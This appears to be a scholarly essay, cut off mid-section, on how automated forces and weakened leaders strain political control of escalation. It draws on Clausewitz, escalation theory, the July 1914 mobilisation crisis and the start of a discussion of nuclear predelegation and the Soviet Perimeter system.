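# Political control of escalation when armed forces are automated and leaders are weakened

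## Clausewitz's three forces, escalation and the control of armed forces

Political control of escalation is the ability of people in political office to keep a war within limits, change its course and end it. Theorists have argued about the extent of that ability since the 1830s, when the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's unfinished *On War* was published. Political control is strained because armed forces settle much of what they will do before a war begins, in mobilisation plans, standing orders and, increasingly, software. It is also strained because the leaders who should direct those forces may be dead, ill, out of contact, politically weak or badly informed when a decision is needed.

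In a hypothetical war, a coastal missile battery has orders to fire at enemy warships whenever its radar finds them in range, and to continue until the head of state orders a ceasefire. An air strike kills the head of state on the first morning. The constitutional successor is in hiding, and the crew cannot tell his orders from forgeries. The enemy offers a truce, but the crew still have missiles, targets and valid orders, so they keep firing without any mutiny or malfunction. Iran's "mosaic defence" is designed to work in a similar way, with provincial Revolutionary Guard commands able to fight without orders from Tehran. Can a war stay limited under such conditions?

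### Why wars tend to extremes, and why they usually stop short

Clausewitz defined war as an act of violence meant to make an opponent do our will. In the first chapter of *On War*, he derived from this definition three "reciprocal actions", each of which pushes both sides to escalate.

1. Force. A side that uses violence without restraint gains an advantage over a side that holds back, so the other side has to match it. The only ceiling is what each can do to the other.
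2. Aim. Until I have defeated my enemy, he may defeat me. Each side therefore has to try to disarm the other completely, even if the original quarrel was over something small.
3. Effort. An enemy's power of resistance is the product of his means and the strength of his will. Means can be roughly counted, but will can only be guessed at from his motives. Each side raises its own effort above its estimate of that product, and the other side does the same.

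No real war follows the logic of escalation to the end. Clausewitz thought a war would do so only if it broke out suddenly, unconnected to the two states' earlier history, if it consisted of a single blow or several simultaneous ones, and if it contained its own complete solution, with the political aftermath calculated beforehand. Actual wars come in successive acts, and both sides use each act to judge the next. They also contain long pauses. Defence is stronger than attack, so a side with reason to act may still prefer to wait, and a commander with only uncertain reports tends to overestimate his opponent. Clausewitz valued these pauses because they let danger subside and leave time to repair mistakes. Unbroken action would inflame feelings, tie each act more tightly to the one before it, and drive the war back towards the extreme.

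Clausewitz argued in the chapter that policy can still direct a war once it has begun, because real war always lasts long enough for a guiding intelligence to influence its course. If war were pure violence, he wrote, policy would lose control as soon as it had started one, just as an exploding mine can go only where "preparatory arrangements" have pointed it. His argument depends on the speed of war, and it suited armies that marched on foot. It is much less secure for a force like the missile battery, whose preparatory arrangements cover most of what it will do and whose acts follow one another within minutes.

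Clausewitz described the same relation between fighting and purpose in terms of language. Saunders (2020) opens *Logic and Grammar* with the passage from Book 8, chapter 6B, which says that war's "grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic". Grammar is how forces fight, which includes tactics and, on the historian Hew Strachan's reading, strategy as well. Logic is the purpose, which policy has to supply. According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, policymakers who have accepted the grammar of combat can still change the aims, change the level of effort, and decide when the losses outweigh the gains. The battery's grammar is faultless, since it finds ships and hits them, but it has no one who can make those decisions.

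### The dispute over the trinity

Clausewitz ends the first chapter of *On War*, in section 28, by describing every war as a "wonderful trinity" of three tendencies. The first is hatred and violence, which work like a blind instinct. The second is the play of chance and probability, which gives room for courage and talent. The third is war's subordination to policy, which makes it a matter for reason. He tied hatred more to the people, chance more to the general and his army, and policy more to the government. The balance of the three tendencies varies from war to war, and he thought a theory that left one out, or fixed the relation between them, would immediately contradict reality.

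Many later readers have taken the trinity to be the people, the army and the government themselves. Harry Summers, an American colonel, read it that way in his 1982 book on the Vietnam War, and his reading gave American officers a convenient way to explain what had gone wrong there. In 1991 the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld used the same reading to criticize Clausewitz. He argued that guerrillas, militias and warlords have no clear division between people, army and government, so future war would be "non-trinitarian" and *On War* would be a book about a vanished kind of state.

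Villacres and Bassford (1995), in *Reclaiming the Clausewitzian Trinity*, answered by going back to Clausewitz's text. The passage lists the three tendencies first, and only afterwards says that they are "mainly" connected with the three groups. Politicians have passions too, soldiers belong to the people, and in a democracy the people share in calculating policy. Strachan went further in *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (2007) and accused van Creveld of inventing "trinitarian war" in order to reject it. The critics are plainly right about what Clausewitz wrote. Bassford himself had used the people-army-government version in a book a year before the 1995 paper, although he knew it differed from the text, which suggests that the version is convenient. But according to The Strategy Bridge's *Disruption in the Trinity*, another Clausewitz scholar, Antulio Echevarria, thinks it equally wrong to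 drop the institutions, since Clausewitz did connect the forces to them.

Whether the trinity is a list of groups or a set of forces matters once machines replace soldiers. If it is a list of groups, a robot army removes one member and a strike on the cabinet removes another, and Clausewitz has nothing to offer on the war that remains. If it is a set of forces, all three are still present, and the question is how each now enters the fighting. Chance enters through a misread radar return or a jammed data link instead of through exhausted infantry. Hatred can persist at home and in headquarters whether or not the weapons have crews. Policy is harder to trace, because in the battery's case the only policy left is an order from a leader who is now dead. Echevarria's point that reason has to reach the guns through an office the gunners recognise also applies here.

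An armed force can escape political direction without being automated. Villacres and Bassford took their example from the Bosnian War, which was still going on as they wrote. Slobodan Milošević had stirred up Serbian national feeling to keep himself in power, but he lost control of it. When Bosnian Serb atrocities began to threaten his own future, he changed policy and cut off support, and the Bosnian Serb army became in effect an independent force under its own leaders. He was alive, in office and well informed throughout. His earlier direction of the war had been neither wise nor disinterested, and Clausewitz knew that policy can serve the vanity and private interests of those in power. Political direction in this sense means only the ability to steer a force, whether the aims are good or bad.

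### Software among the three forces

In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18), F. G. Hoffman, a retired American Marine officer and defence analyst, examined each of the trinity's three forces. He expected automated messaging to make it easier to stir up or calm a population, and robots at the front to weaken the public's connection to the war. Governments might then start small wars more readily and keep them going longer. He expected chance to remain because machines do not tire or panic but still break down, their algorithms degrade, and they may learn to behave in ways nobody intended.

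Hoffman worried mainly about policy. Cyber attacks and very fast missiles shorten the time for a decision, so governments will have to delegate authority to respond in advance, and political direction may weaken as a result. He asked whether that direction would pass to the machines, grow weaker or disappear, but did not fully settle the matter. *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in 2019, goes further. It argues that artificial intelligence brings a new source of rational calculation into war, which decades from now may deserve recognition as an element in its own right. Clausewitz assigned political objects to the government alone, whereas under this argument artificial intelligence would also do some of the reasoning.

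The reply is that calculating and having a purpose are different things. A program can work out the best order in which to destroy forty radars, but somebody has to want them destroyed for a reason. On this view, software changes how people fight but not what they fight for. Hoffman himself reached a similar conclusion, that war remains an instrument of policy as long as people direct wars, write the code and field the machines. Alison Morton, a Royal Air Force officer, likewise expects war to remain a "politically-directed human endeavour", in the words of Morton's abstract. *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Alloui-Cros, 2022) answers no on three grounds, as summarised in a later article in the same magazine: AI shortens timeframes but cannot take complex decisions, it carries human biases and serves human ends, and people will always have a choice about the course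 a war takes.

The last of these grounds is weak. People as a species may always have a choice, but the battery's crew have none under their orders, and the man who had one is dead. An order's purpose can be sound when it is written and senseless a week later. *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023), which summarises Alloui-Cros, mostly speculates about conscious machines far cleverer than people. But its point that a side expecting relentless automated attack must prepare an equally relentless defence does not depend on such machines. Programmers can write political limits into both systems. These are better preparatory arrangements than those for Clausewitz's mine, but as with the mine, policy has more influence before the fighting than during it.

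The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that machines can run less of an armed force than enthusiasts suppose. He divided a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, but it still needs plentiful, representative data and a settled judgement about what counts as a good outcome, both of which stable institutions supply. A ride-hailing firm, for example, has data on millions of past trips and knows what it wants from the next one. Wars, however, are rare, the enemy tries to make each one unlike the last, and governments, services and allies disagree about their aims. Lindsay checked war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had set out for tasks that suit machine learning, and found that it failed nearly all of them. Tolerance for error seemed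 easier to meet, but not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues. He expected automation to work best in logistics, administration and other military work that most resembles peacetime activity.

Lindsay also repeated a warning that the computer scientist David Parnas gave in the 1980s. Parnas had resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions. He observed that military software becomes reliable when people repair it in the field, as programmers did in Vietnam, where they left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks. A missile-defence battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for such repairs.

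Lindsay's forecast that war at machine speed would always be ten years away has aged badly. By September 2026, *War and Technology*, from the French institute Ifri, was warning that humans risked quickly losing control over entire aspects of military operations, citing Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Lindsay's reasoning about data and judgement has held up better. A rule written for one set of conditions keeps operating after those conditions have gone, and few events change them as completely as the death of a government. He also described how war can escalate without any malfunction. An opponent can learn little from robots about how much suffering their owners will accept, and so may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or prolonging it.

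### Escalation: ladders, limits and mistakes

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It therefore depends partly on how the sides see an act. If a battery fires ten missiles a day for a month and the enemy stops shooting during that time, the thirtieth day's fire may look like a new attack even though the rate has not risen.

The best-known model of escalation is the ladder of 44 rungs that the American strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Escalation* (1965). It runs from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", in which each side fires everything it has without further calculation. Thresholds, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, separate groups of rungs. The ladder is useful for asking what a government might do next and what it would give up by doing so. It also assumes that someone considers the rungs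 above and below before deciding whether to escalate further.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies manage to stop escalating at a particular point by tacitly settling on limits both can see, such as a river, a frontier, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The Yalu River, on the Chinese border, was such a limit in the Korean War. Both sides can recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit, whereas nobody knows where "only a few nuclear weapons" ends. Such limits survive an occasional breach if the injured side can take it for an error, or for the act of a local commander whose superiors will restrain him. When no superiors are left to do so, that charitable reading becomes hard to sustain.

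In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen described how a war could escalate without anyone choosing it. NATO, fighting a purely conventional war, might sink Soviet missile submarines or destroy early-warning radars because they were in the way of its operations. Soviet leaders could interpret these losses as preparation for a nuclear first strike. The people who gave NATO's orders would have done so deliberately, without expecting them to cause a nuclear crisis.

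Analysts distinguish three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a leader means to escalate. In inadvertent escalation, a leader intends the act but does not foresee how the other side will take it. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a stray missile or an officer exceeding his orders. All three definitions depend on what someone in authority intended, and automated or standing orders make them harder to apply because the intention may be months old. Such cases are best classified by what the person who set the rule intended. If he wanted fire to continue after his own death and accepted the consequences, the escalation is deliberate. If he wanted the fire but did not foresee a truce, it is inadvertent. If the radar mistook a ferry for a frigate, it is accidental.

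### Control over weapons and over generals

The designers of nuclear command systems met a version of the battery's problem early. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the American political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never problem. Weapons must always work when a proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Measures that serve one requirement often undermine the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal one if the capital has been destroyed. Feaver called systems that keep the decision at the top assertive, and those that pass it down the chain of command delegative. Governments that fear decapitation, an attack meant to kill leaders or cut them off from their forces, are drawn towards delegative control, because under strict assertive control a successful strike on a few people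 could leave the country unable to use its weapons.

The always/never problem is mainly about starting to fire, but stopping raises a separate difficulty. An order that was proper when given still looks proper after the person who gave it has died and the situation that justified it has passed. A command system can satisfy both "always" and "never" at launch but have no way to detect that its authority to continue has expired.

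In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington favoured what he called objective control, in which politicians set the aims and officers run the fighting within their own professional sphere. He argued that this autonomy keeps officers out of politics. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian and then the German general staff, had already held that policy must "never interfere in the conduct of the war itself", in the wording that Saunders quotes from a later German general. American soldiers traditionally took the same view, expressed in a line that Bassford quotes in *Clausewitz in America Today*, "Strategy begins where politics end".

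Eliot Cohen disagreed. His *Supreme Command* (2002) studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who questioned their generals relentlessly and sometimes overruled them on military matters. Cohen called the right relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak frankly and the politician has the last word. Clausewitz's view is closer to Cohen's. He wanted policy to influence operations continuously, as far as the forces it had released would permit, and he proposed bringing the commander-in-chief into the cabinet. He originally wrote that this would let the cabinet share in the general's main decisions, but the German edition of 1853 changed the sentence to say that the general would share in the cabinet's decisions.

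Huntington's arrangement is much easier to automate than Cohen's, because politicians approve an aim and a set of rules, and a plan or a program carries them out. Cohen's arrangement needs a living politician and an officer who can argue with that politician. A force organized on Huntington's model can therefore keep fighting competently after its political leaders are gone, but nobody in it has the authority to change the war's aim.

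### Weakened leaders, subordinates and machines

"Weakened leadership" covers five conditions that do different damage.

When a leader dies, political control depends on whether the forces accept a successor. After Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, control passed to Admiral Dönitz, whom he had named to succeed him, and Dönitz authorised a general surrender about a week later.

A leader may be alive, competent and entitled to decide, but cut off from the forces because there is no communications link they can trust. In this case too, a successor may exist but be of no use.

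Illness or exhaustion may incapacitate a leader. Because the office is not vacant, nobody else clearly holds its powers, and the people around the leader may have reasons to hide his condition. Woodrow Wilson's wife and doctor hid his after his stroke in 1919.

A politically weak leader can order the army to stop but would lose office by doing so, or doubts that the army would obey. Napoleon fits this description even though he commanded his army in person. Saunders cites an argument that in 1812 Napoleon had to keep advancing to hold on to support in Paris, so the Tsar could deny him success by declining to ask for peace. Unlike a dead leader, a leader in this position may widen the war.

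Finally, a leader may be unable to judge events independently because everything he knows about them comes from a staff, an intelligence service or a decision-support system (software that analyses data and recommends options). Such a leader can be healthy, popular and fully able to communicate. He can order a halt at any moment but may see no reason to, especially if he or his staff show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

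Before a war, governments can provide for all this by relying on subordinates, machines or both. Delegation gives subordinates authority to act without asking; predelegation does so before the event that calls for action. In automation, a machine carries out a task under rules or a model set beforehand, whether or not a person approves each act. Both settle choices early, but they fail in different ways. A lieutenant with delegated authority may hear on the radio that the war is over, doubt his orders and hold fire for an hour. He may also want revenge for his dead president. A machine will do neither unless someone has provided for it. Hoffman thought the difficult task was to build learning systems that recognise when to break their own rules. But a machine is somewhat more certain than a lieutenant to keep to a limit. If its designers set it to cease fire at midnight on the third day,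 it will do so unless it has a fault.

### The claim under test

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that sounds compelling and may be wrong.

1. A war stays limited only if somebody can revise the use of force while it is going on.
2. Automation settles choices about force before events arrive.
3. Weakened leaders cannot revise those choices.
4. So escalation runs on.

The first premise comes from Clausewitz, and it is too strong. Some limits hold even if no one revises the plan, because a battery runs out of missiles and a short-range weapon cannot reach the enemy's capital. Designers can also build in restraint. The second premise is true almost by definition, but how much it matters depends on which choices were settled and whether anyone kept a way to reopen them, such as a planned pause. The third combines five conditions that need separate treatment, and it leaves out everyone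 except the leader, although a successor, a general or a tired crew may revise the plan instead.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion also requires that the arrangement continue or expand by default. If a unit has standing orders to cease fire when it loses contact with the capital, it will stop firing when the leadership's death cuts that contact. A force that continues at the same level has not yet escalated. Escalation then requires the other side to treat the continued fire as significant and respond, as in Clausewitz's account of reciprocal actions.

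Time sets a further condition, which applies to healthy governments as much as to broken ones. A halt prevents the next irreversible act only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit < time until that act.

If a missile battery fires every ten minutes, and its government needs three minutes to learn of a truce offer, twenty to agree to accept it and five to get an authenticated order through, the battery will fire two or three more missiles in those 28 minutes. The delay can come from noticing the offer, deciding on it or transmitting the order. Transmission was the problem in the War of 1812. American and British negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the two armies fought the battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, before the news had crossed the Atlantic (the treaty still awaited ratification). A leader who depends on others for information is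 slow to notice, and one who is ill or politically weak is slow to decide. After a leader's death, the decision has to wait for the succession. Automation usually shortens the time between launches, but automated sensors and data links can also speed up noticing and transmitting, so whether automation makes a halt harder depends on the case.

Four questions do most of that work:

- What had people decided beforehand, in plans, standing orders or software?
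- Who could still change it or stop it, and would the forces have obeyed in time?
- What condition were the political leaders in?
- What did the public do: press for more force, press for an end, or hardly notice?

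## July 1914: mobilisation plans and hesitant rulers

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. A week later Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too. People, not machines, made the decisions, but general staffs had worked out in peacetime how each army would assemble and, in Germany's case, which countries it would invade. Nicholas II of Russia tried to hold his army back on the evening of 29 July, and Wilhelm II of Germany tried to do the same on 1 August. Both were alive and in office, with access to a telephone, so they should have been as able as any leader to revise a plan in time.

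### How an army mobilised

Mobilisation turned a peacetime army into one that could fight. Reservists reported to their depots, drew rifles and boots, joined their regiments and travelled by rail to an assembly area near the frontier. The speed of mobilisation depended on the railways. According to *The First World War*, a history of the war and the end of the Habsburg monarchy, the lines to Russia's deployment zones could carry 260 trains a day, and the four lines towards Austria's border with Serbia could carry 112. Infantry who arrived without their artillery or field bakeries were of little use, and a train that left out of turn delayed the ones behind it. Staff officers therefore fixed the number and order of departures, and a new schedule took about a year to prepare.

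Wilhelm II's short mobilisation order, which German History in Documents and Images prints as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, put the army and navy on a war footing "in accordance with the mobilization plans". It set 2 August as the first day of mobilisation, and that date was the only part of the order he still had to choose.

Most armies could mobilise and then wait. *Military Operations*, a history of the campaign, records that on 30 July the French government forbade its troops to pass a line averaging 10 kilometres inside the frontier, to avoid incidents. The German plan had no such pause. According to Sass (2014) in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and expected Russia to assemble slowly, so the plan allotted six weeks to beating France before the army turned east.

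Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, explained the plan's route in his *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* ("Reflections and Recollections"), written in November 1914. France had fortified its eastern border, and he believed that only a march through Belgium would force the French army to fight in the open. His predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had meant to cross the southern Netherlands as well. Moltke dropped that part to avoid making another enemy, but his right wing then had to pass through the narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border. He therefore needed to capture the Belgian fortress of Liège at once, with its railway intact, and set a surprise attack for 5 August. Assembling the army also depended on Luxembourg's railways, so the 16th Division was to occupy the duchy on the first day of mobilisation. The mobilisation schedule thus included the invasion of two neutral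 countries. Moltke drafted the demand for passage through Belgium on 26 July, two days before Austria declared war on Serbia.

The hurry rested partly on a mistaken belief that attackers would win quickly. Van Evera (1984) found that this belief was growing among Europeans, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defence. The German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected a "brief storm".

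### Nicholas II stops and restarts, 29 to 30 July

According to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*, Nicholas signed two mobilisation decrees on the morning of 29 July, one against Austria-Hungary alone and the other against Germany as well. His generals wanted the second because they had never prepared a workable mobilisation against Austria alone and feared that starting one would disrupt a later general mobilisation. But Nicholas's cousin Wilhelm had telegraphed that Berlin was trying to broker an agreement between Austria and Russia, and that evening Nicholas cancelled the general order and let only the partial one go out, and the army obeyed.

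The Tsar's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, was appalled, as were the war minister and the chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich. All three thought that any delay threatened disaster on the battlefield, according to *July 30th, 1914* (2014), part of a blog chronicle of the war. On the afternoon of 30 July, Sazonov put the case for general mobilisation to the Tsar at his summer residence on the Baltic. Nicholas was nervous and irritable, and said he did not want the responsibility for sending thousands upon thousands of men to their deaths. He gave way shortly after four o'clock. Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich and, in the popular retelling by Daily Kos' *WWI The Death of Peace XVI Emperors Talk Men March*, told him he could now smash his telephone. The remark may have been embellished in retelling, but there was reason to worry that the Tsar would change his mind, since he had already done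 so once.

Wilhelm appealed to Nicholas again to stop. According to the text in *This Day In History*, Nicholas replied on 31 July that this was "technically impossible" and that Austria's mobilisation had made the Russian preparations obligatory. The second reason was political, and the first had become true only in the past day. On the 29th he could stop general mobilisation with little disruption because the order had not yet gone out. By the 31st the order had reached garrisons across the empire and reservists were on the move. Calling them back would have left Russia in confusion beside two hostile neighbours.

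### Wilhelm II turns the army east, 1 August

Wilhelm ordered German mobilisation at five in the afternoon on 1 August. Moltke was on his way back to the general staff when a message recalled him to the palace. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had telegraphed that the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would promise to keep France out of the war if Germany did nothing hostile to France. Bethmann and the Emperor were delighted. Wilhelm told Moltke that they would simply deploy the whole army in the east.

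Moltke refused to redirect the army east. He said that deploying a million men could not be improvised, because the plan took a full year's work and could not be changed once settled. If the Emperor insisted, he would get a disorderly crowd of armed men with nothing to eat. Wilhelm answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer!" Moltke also objected that France was already mobilising and would attack the German rear, but by his own account this made no impression on anyone. He eventually prevailed with the argument about railway deployment, and Wilhelm agreed that the army should assemble as planned, mostly in the west, after which large parts of it could go east. Wilhelm then telegraphed George V that for "technical reasons" he could no longer countermand mobilisation, but that he would not attack France if British forces guaranteed its neutrality. Weapons and Warfare, a military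 history blog, quotes his closing hope that France would "not become nervous".

The remaining question was whether to occupy Luxembourg. Bethmann said that doing so would threaten France directly and make the British offer worthless. Without asking Moltke, Wilhelm had an aide order the 16th Division, at Trier, to stay out of the duchy. Moltke protested that he needed Luxembourg's railways, and Wilhelm told him to use others. Moltke went home and wept. When a subordinate brought him the written confirmation of the order, he threw down his pen and refused to sign.

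At eleven that night Wilhelm sent for Moltke again. George V had telegraphed that he knew of no British guarantee and that Lichnowsky must have misunderstood. "Now you can do what you want," Wilhelm said. Moltke ordered the division in. To justify the new order, he added that news of French mobilisation had just arrived, although he had known of it since that afternoon. German troops entered Luxembourg the same night by bicycle, car and train and met no resistance, according to El labrador y la serpiente (2020), a blog that reposts Holger Herwig's history of the Marne campaign.

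Moltke wrote his account from memory, while ill and after losing his command, and he warned that some of the dates might be wrong. But the account reflects badly on him, which is a reason to believe much of it. The telegram to George V also supports what he wrote about technical reasons.

The halt at Luxembourg suggests that the Kaiser could still override the war plan. Wilhelm knew little about railways, but with one order he suspended the first act of the invasion over the protests of Moltke, his chief of staff. He lifted the suspension because the British offer had turned out not to exist. On the larger matter, the deployment of the whole army, he gave in because he couldn't tell whether what Moltke said about it was true. He was healthy and in contact with his staff, but he was weakened as a leader because he depended on them for the facts.

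### The uncle's answer

The uncle Wilhelm mentioned, the elder Moltke, had clashed with a political leader over the conduct of a war. During the war of 1870–71, Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, complained that Moltke's staff shut him out of its meetings and kept news from him. During the siege of Paris, Bismarck wanted to bombard the city and make peace before neutral powers could interfere. Moltke preferred to starve the city and keep fighting the French armies in the provinces until France could no longer resist.

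Moltke and Bismarck also disagreed in principle. Moltke's rule against political interference in the conduct of war meant that politicians should have no say until the fighting was over. Bismarck, who was closer to Clausewitz on this point, thought that when and how to stop was a political matter throughout. King Wilhelm I, whom both men served, sided with Bismarck in late January 1871, and an armistice followed within days.

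In 1871 the generals wanted to keep politics out of a war already under way. By 1914 the general staff had built political decisions into the mobilisation schedule, since an army that followed it would attack France whatever France did and would enter two neutral countries on the way. The elder Moltke would probably have disliked that schedule. In old age he warned that Germany "dare not hope" to beat one enemy quickly in the west and then turn on the other, in a passage that El labrador y la serpiente reprints. His later plans had the army defend in the west and attack in the east, so Wilhelm may well have been right about what the younger Moltke's uncle would have said.

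### Did the timetables cause the war?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick 2011, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*), and he later called a book *War by Timetable* (1969). On this view, governments mobilised to deter their rivals or to be safe, and the German schedule then led from mobilisation to invasion before the diplomats could finish negotiating. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, compares sending the first train to pressing the nuclear button, though he adds that stopping the trains was difficult but "not technically impossible".

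Thomas Schelling used the case in *Arms and Influence* to argue that two governments that would both prefer peace can still end up at war if moving first gives an advantage, because each side's precautions alarm the other and push it to act sooner. He proposed building forces that can safely wait.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that anyone was taken by surprise. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents his case and two replies. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on preparations that would let it mobilise faster. It tried to keep them secret, which would have been pointless if it had thought them harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy during such preparations, and on 30 July 1914 the French advised Russia to announce a slowdown but continue preparing. General Dobrorolsky,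 who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section, later wrote that the war was settled after 24 July and that the telegrams between governments were for show. Trachtenberg thinks this may be too extreme.

The Germans learned of the Russian preparations. Moltke warned on 28 July that the military position was growing worse "from day to day", and on Trachtenberg's reading the generals pressed for action mainly because of what they were learning about Russia. Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing, but news of the partial mobilisation changed his mind, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. By then Grey was offering to obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Austria if it agreed to mediation. Russia's general mobilisation cut these efforts short.

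Trachtenberg grants that much to the historians who blame mobilisation timetables for the war. But he points out that the governments had become interested in a settlement only because the military measures had frightened them. He borrows another of Schelling's ideas, that a crisis is a "competition in risk taking", and argues that without the mobilisations Bethmann would have gone on thinking that Russia was bluffing. This refutes Taylor's view that the statesmen were helpless, but it does less to show that they could have turned back. Sazonov may have understood on 30 July that general mobilisation probably meant war, and still have left nobody enough time to undo it.

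Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, in their replies to Trachtenberg, both think he spreads responsibility for the war too evenly. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local one because they expected Russia to become too strong for them later, and that the order in which the powers mobilised is therefore a distraction. If he is right, mobilisation timetables explain even less about why the war began. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* uses newly discovered archives and also concludes that German decision-makers knowingly risked war.

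1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* describes how Austria-Hungary's ministers agreed on 7 July to provoke a war with Serbia by means of an ultimatum. They later deliberately timed its delivery for when the French president, Raymond Poincaré, would be at sea after a state visit to Russia. He did not land in France until 29 July, and his government had no effective leadership in the meantime. Of all the leaders in the crisis, Poincaré and the ministers travelling with him came closest to being cut off.

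### What the public wanted

Governments paid close attention to public opinion, which pulled them in different directions. Drawing on the work of the historian Dominic Lieven, Trachtenberg shows that the Russian press and educated society pressed for a hard line over Serbia. Poincaré knew that the French would not happily go to war for Serbia, so his government took care to let Germany attack first. When Germany declared war on 3 August, he noted that no declaration of war had ever caused "such satisfaction". Bethmann likewise wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Germans would see the war as self-defence, and for a few days he resisted generals who were impatient to begin. The need for public support delayed German mobilisation somewhat but did not make it less likely.

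Some of the crowds were enthusiastic. Around 50,000 people surrounded the British embassy in St Petersburg one night and sang the British and Russian anthems, according to Martel (2014). But on 29 July there was a huge anti-war protest at the Cirque Royal in Brussels. In a systematic study of Germany, Verhey (2000) found enthusiasm among intellectuals and much of the upper class, and far more mixed feelings in the rest of the population. He traced the legend of a united, eager nation to conservative newspapers, which treated the crowds in the larger cities on 25 July as representative of all Germans. Officials in Düsseldorf held a meeting on how to get workers in the Ruhr to fly flags, according to the website *The Spirit of 1914*.

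By November Moltke himself believed the legend of the "spirit of 1914", and wrote that all party differences had vanished at a stroke. Ringmar (2017), in *The spirit of 1914*, accepts that scholars have found little evidence of enthusiasm, but wants to keep the idea of a "spirit" by redefining it. However the public mood is described, both emperors yielded in private, Nicholas to his foreign minister and Wilhelm to his chief of staff, and not to a crowd.

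### Could the German army have gone east?

Wilhelm had to take Moltke's word on the evening of 1 August, but another general, Hermann von Staabs, later denied that it was true. Staabs, a former head of the general staff's railway department, published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts") in 1925. According to Weapons and Warfare, the book's tables and charts show how the railways could have carried four armies from the west to the east.

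Staabs was defending his old department, and Moltke, who had died in 1916, could not reply. It was also common to blame Moltke at the time. Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* describes how retired officers argued from 1920 onwards that Germany would almost certainly have won in 1914 if he had carried out Schlieffen's design. Staabs also had years to work out his schedule, while Moltke would have had one night. Staabs's book is good evidence that the staff could have had an eastern plan ready, but weak evidence that Moltke could have produced one on the evening of 1 August. It also does not address his other objection, that an army fighting in Russia would have had a mobilised France at its rear.

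The general staff had an eastern deployment plan until April 1913. When Moltke told the Emperor sixteen months later that such a deployment was impossible, his own staff had made it so by scrapping the plan. Moltke's reasons were as much political as technical. The Foreign Office had told him years earlier that France might stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia, and he had answered that if there was any doubt about France, Germany must declare war on it at once.

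Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, tried to keep his options open with one plan for a war against Serbia alone and another for a war that included Russia. *The First World War* explains that he expected to be able to stop or reroute the trains until the fifth day of mobilisation without losing much time. But when he needed to do so at the end of July, his railway officers told him that the army he had sent towards Serbia would have to finish its journey before it could turn round.

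Having only one war plan narrows a ruler's choice, even when people carry out every step of it. Wilhelm could still refuse to mobilise, and Moltke was convinced that Wilhelm would have refused if Lichnowsky's telegram had come half an hour earlier. Wilhelm could also hold a division at a border for an evening. But he could not fight Russia alone, as he wanted to on 1 August, because nobody had kept a plan for that. He could only decide whether to start the plan he had, and with Russia and France both mobilising, he did not think he could safely hold it back.

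## Retaliation arranged in advance: American predelegation and the Soviet Perimeter system

American and Soviet nuclear planners had to prepare for a war that might kill everyone authorized to order retaliation in its first minutes. A missile from a submarine off the American coast could hit Washington within about 15 minutes. Bombers and missiles elsewhere in the country might survive, but nobody would have the authority to use them. An enemy who expected this had a reason to strike the capital first.

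American presidents secretly gave senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Soviet leaders would not give their generals such permission and instead built Perimeter, a system of sensors, radios and rockets also known as the Dead Hand.

### The command system as a target

In "Nuclear Decapitation" (1981), the American political scientist John Steinbruner argued that the command system was easier to destroy than the weapons, although public debate about the nuclear balance mostly concerned numbers of missiles and warheads. He estimated that fewer than 100 well-placed Soviet warheads would stop American commanders from coordinating their forces, and that 50 would probably be enough to prevent any coherent use of them. Surviving submarine and bomber crews could still do enormous damage on their own, so the attacker could not count on escaping retaliation, but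 no government could direct or stop it.

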